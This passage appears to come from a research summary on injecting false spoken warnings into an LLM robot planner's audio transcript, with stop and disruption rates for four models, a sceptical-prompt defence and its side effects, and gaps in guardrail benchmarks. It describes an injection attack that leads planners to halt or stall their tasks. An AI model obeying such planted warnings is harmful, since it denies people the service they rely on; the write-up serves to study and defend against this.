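The most detailed measurements come from tests of false spoken warnings. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* tested four models as the planner of a simulated home robot. In four-turn conversations, the attacker added false warnings to the transcript of the robot's microphone audio. The table shows how often the robot stopped on those turns, and how often it did anything that didn't advance its task, such as stopping, alerting a person or only acknowledging the message. The last two columns show the same measures when the planner was prompted to treat all audio as unreliable.

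| Planner | Stopped | Any disruption | Stopped, with sceptical prompt | Any disruption, with sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 24.2% | 45.6% | 1.7% | 34.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 78.2% | 86.0% | 16.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 87.0% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The sceptical prompt greatly reduced full stops, but InternVL and Qwen still failed to advance the task on most of the affected turns. Qwen often acknowledged messages without continuing its task even when there was no attack, so the false warnings don't explain all of its disruption. A serious side effect of the prompt was that all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

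Two results suggest better defences. False warnings about things the camera could check, such as a spill on the floor, rarely stopped the robot. A false warning about a fault inside the motor stopped it more often, because the planner had no motor readings to check it against. Giving the planner such readings would let it check more warnings. False warnings also stopped the robot less often when the operator's commands came through a separate text channel. The rate was 2.2% to 3.9% across all the prompts tested, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when commands and background speech both arrived as audio. These tests measured only the planner's decisions, so they don't show how long a real robot would stay stopped.

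None of the six guardrails' scores would reveal this problem, because the researchers measured task completion without attackers and counted harm only when a physical hazard occurred. If false warnings kept a robot in a corridor all day, its hazard success rate and false positive rate would both be zero, even if it never delivered any medicine. A test could detect the problem by adding false warnings to the safe tasks and counting how many the robot still finished on time.
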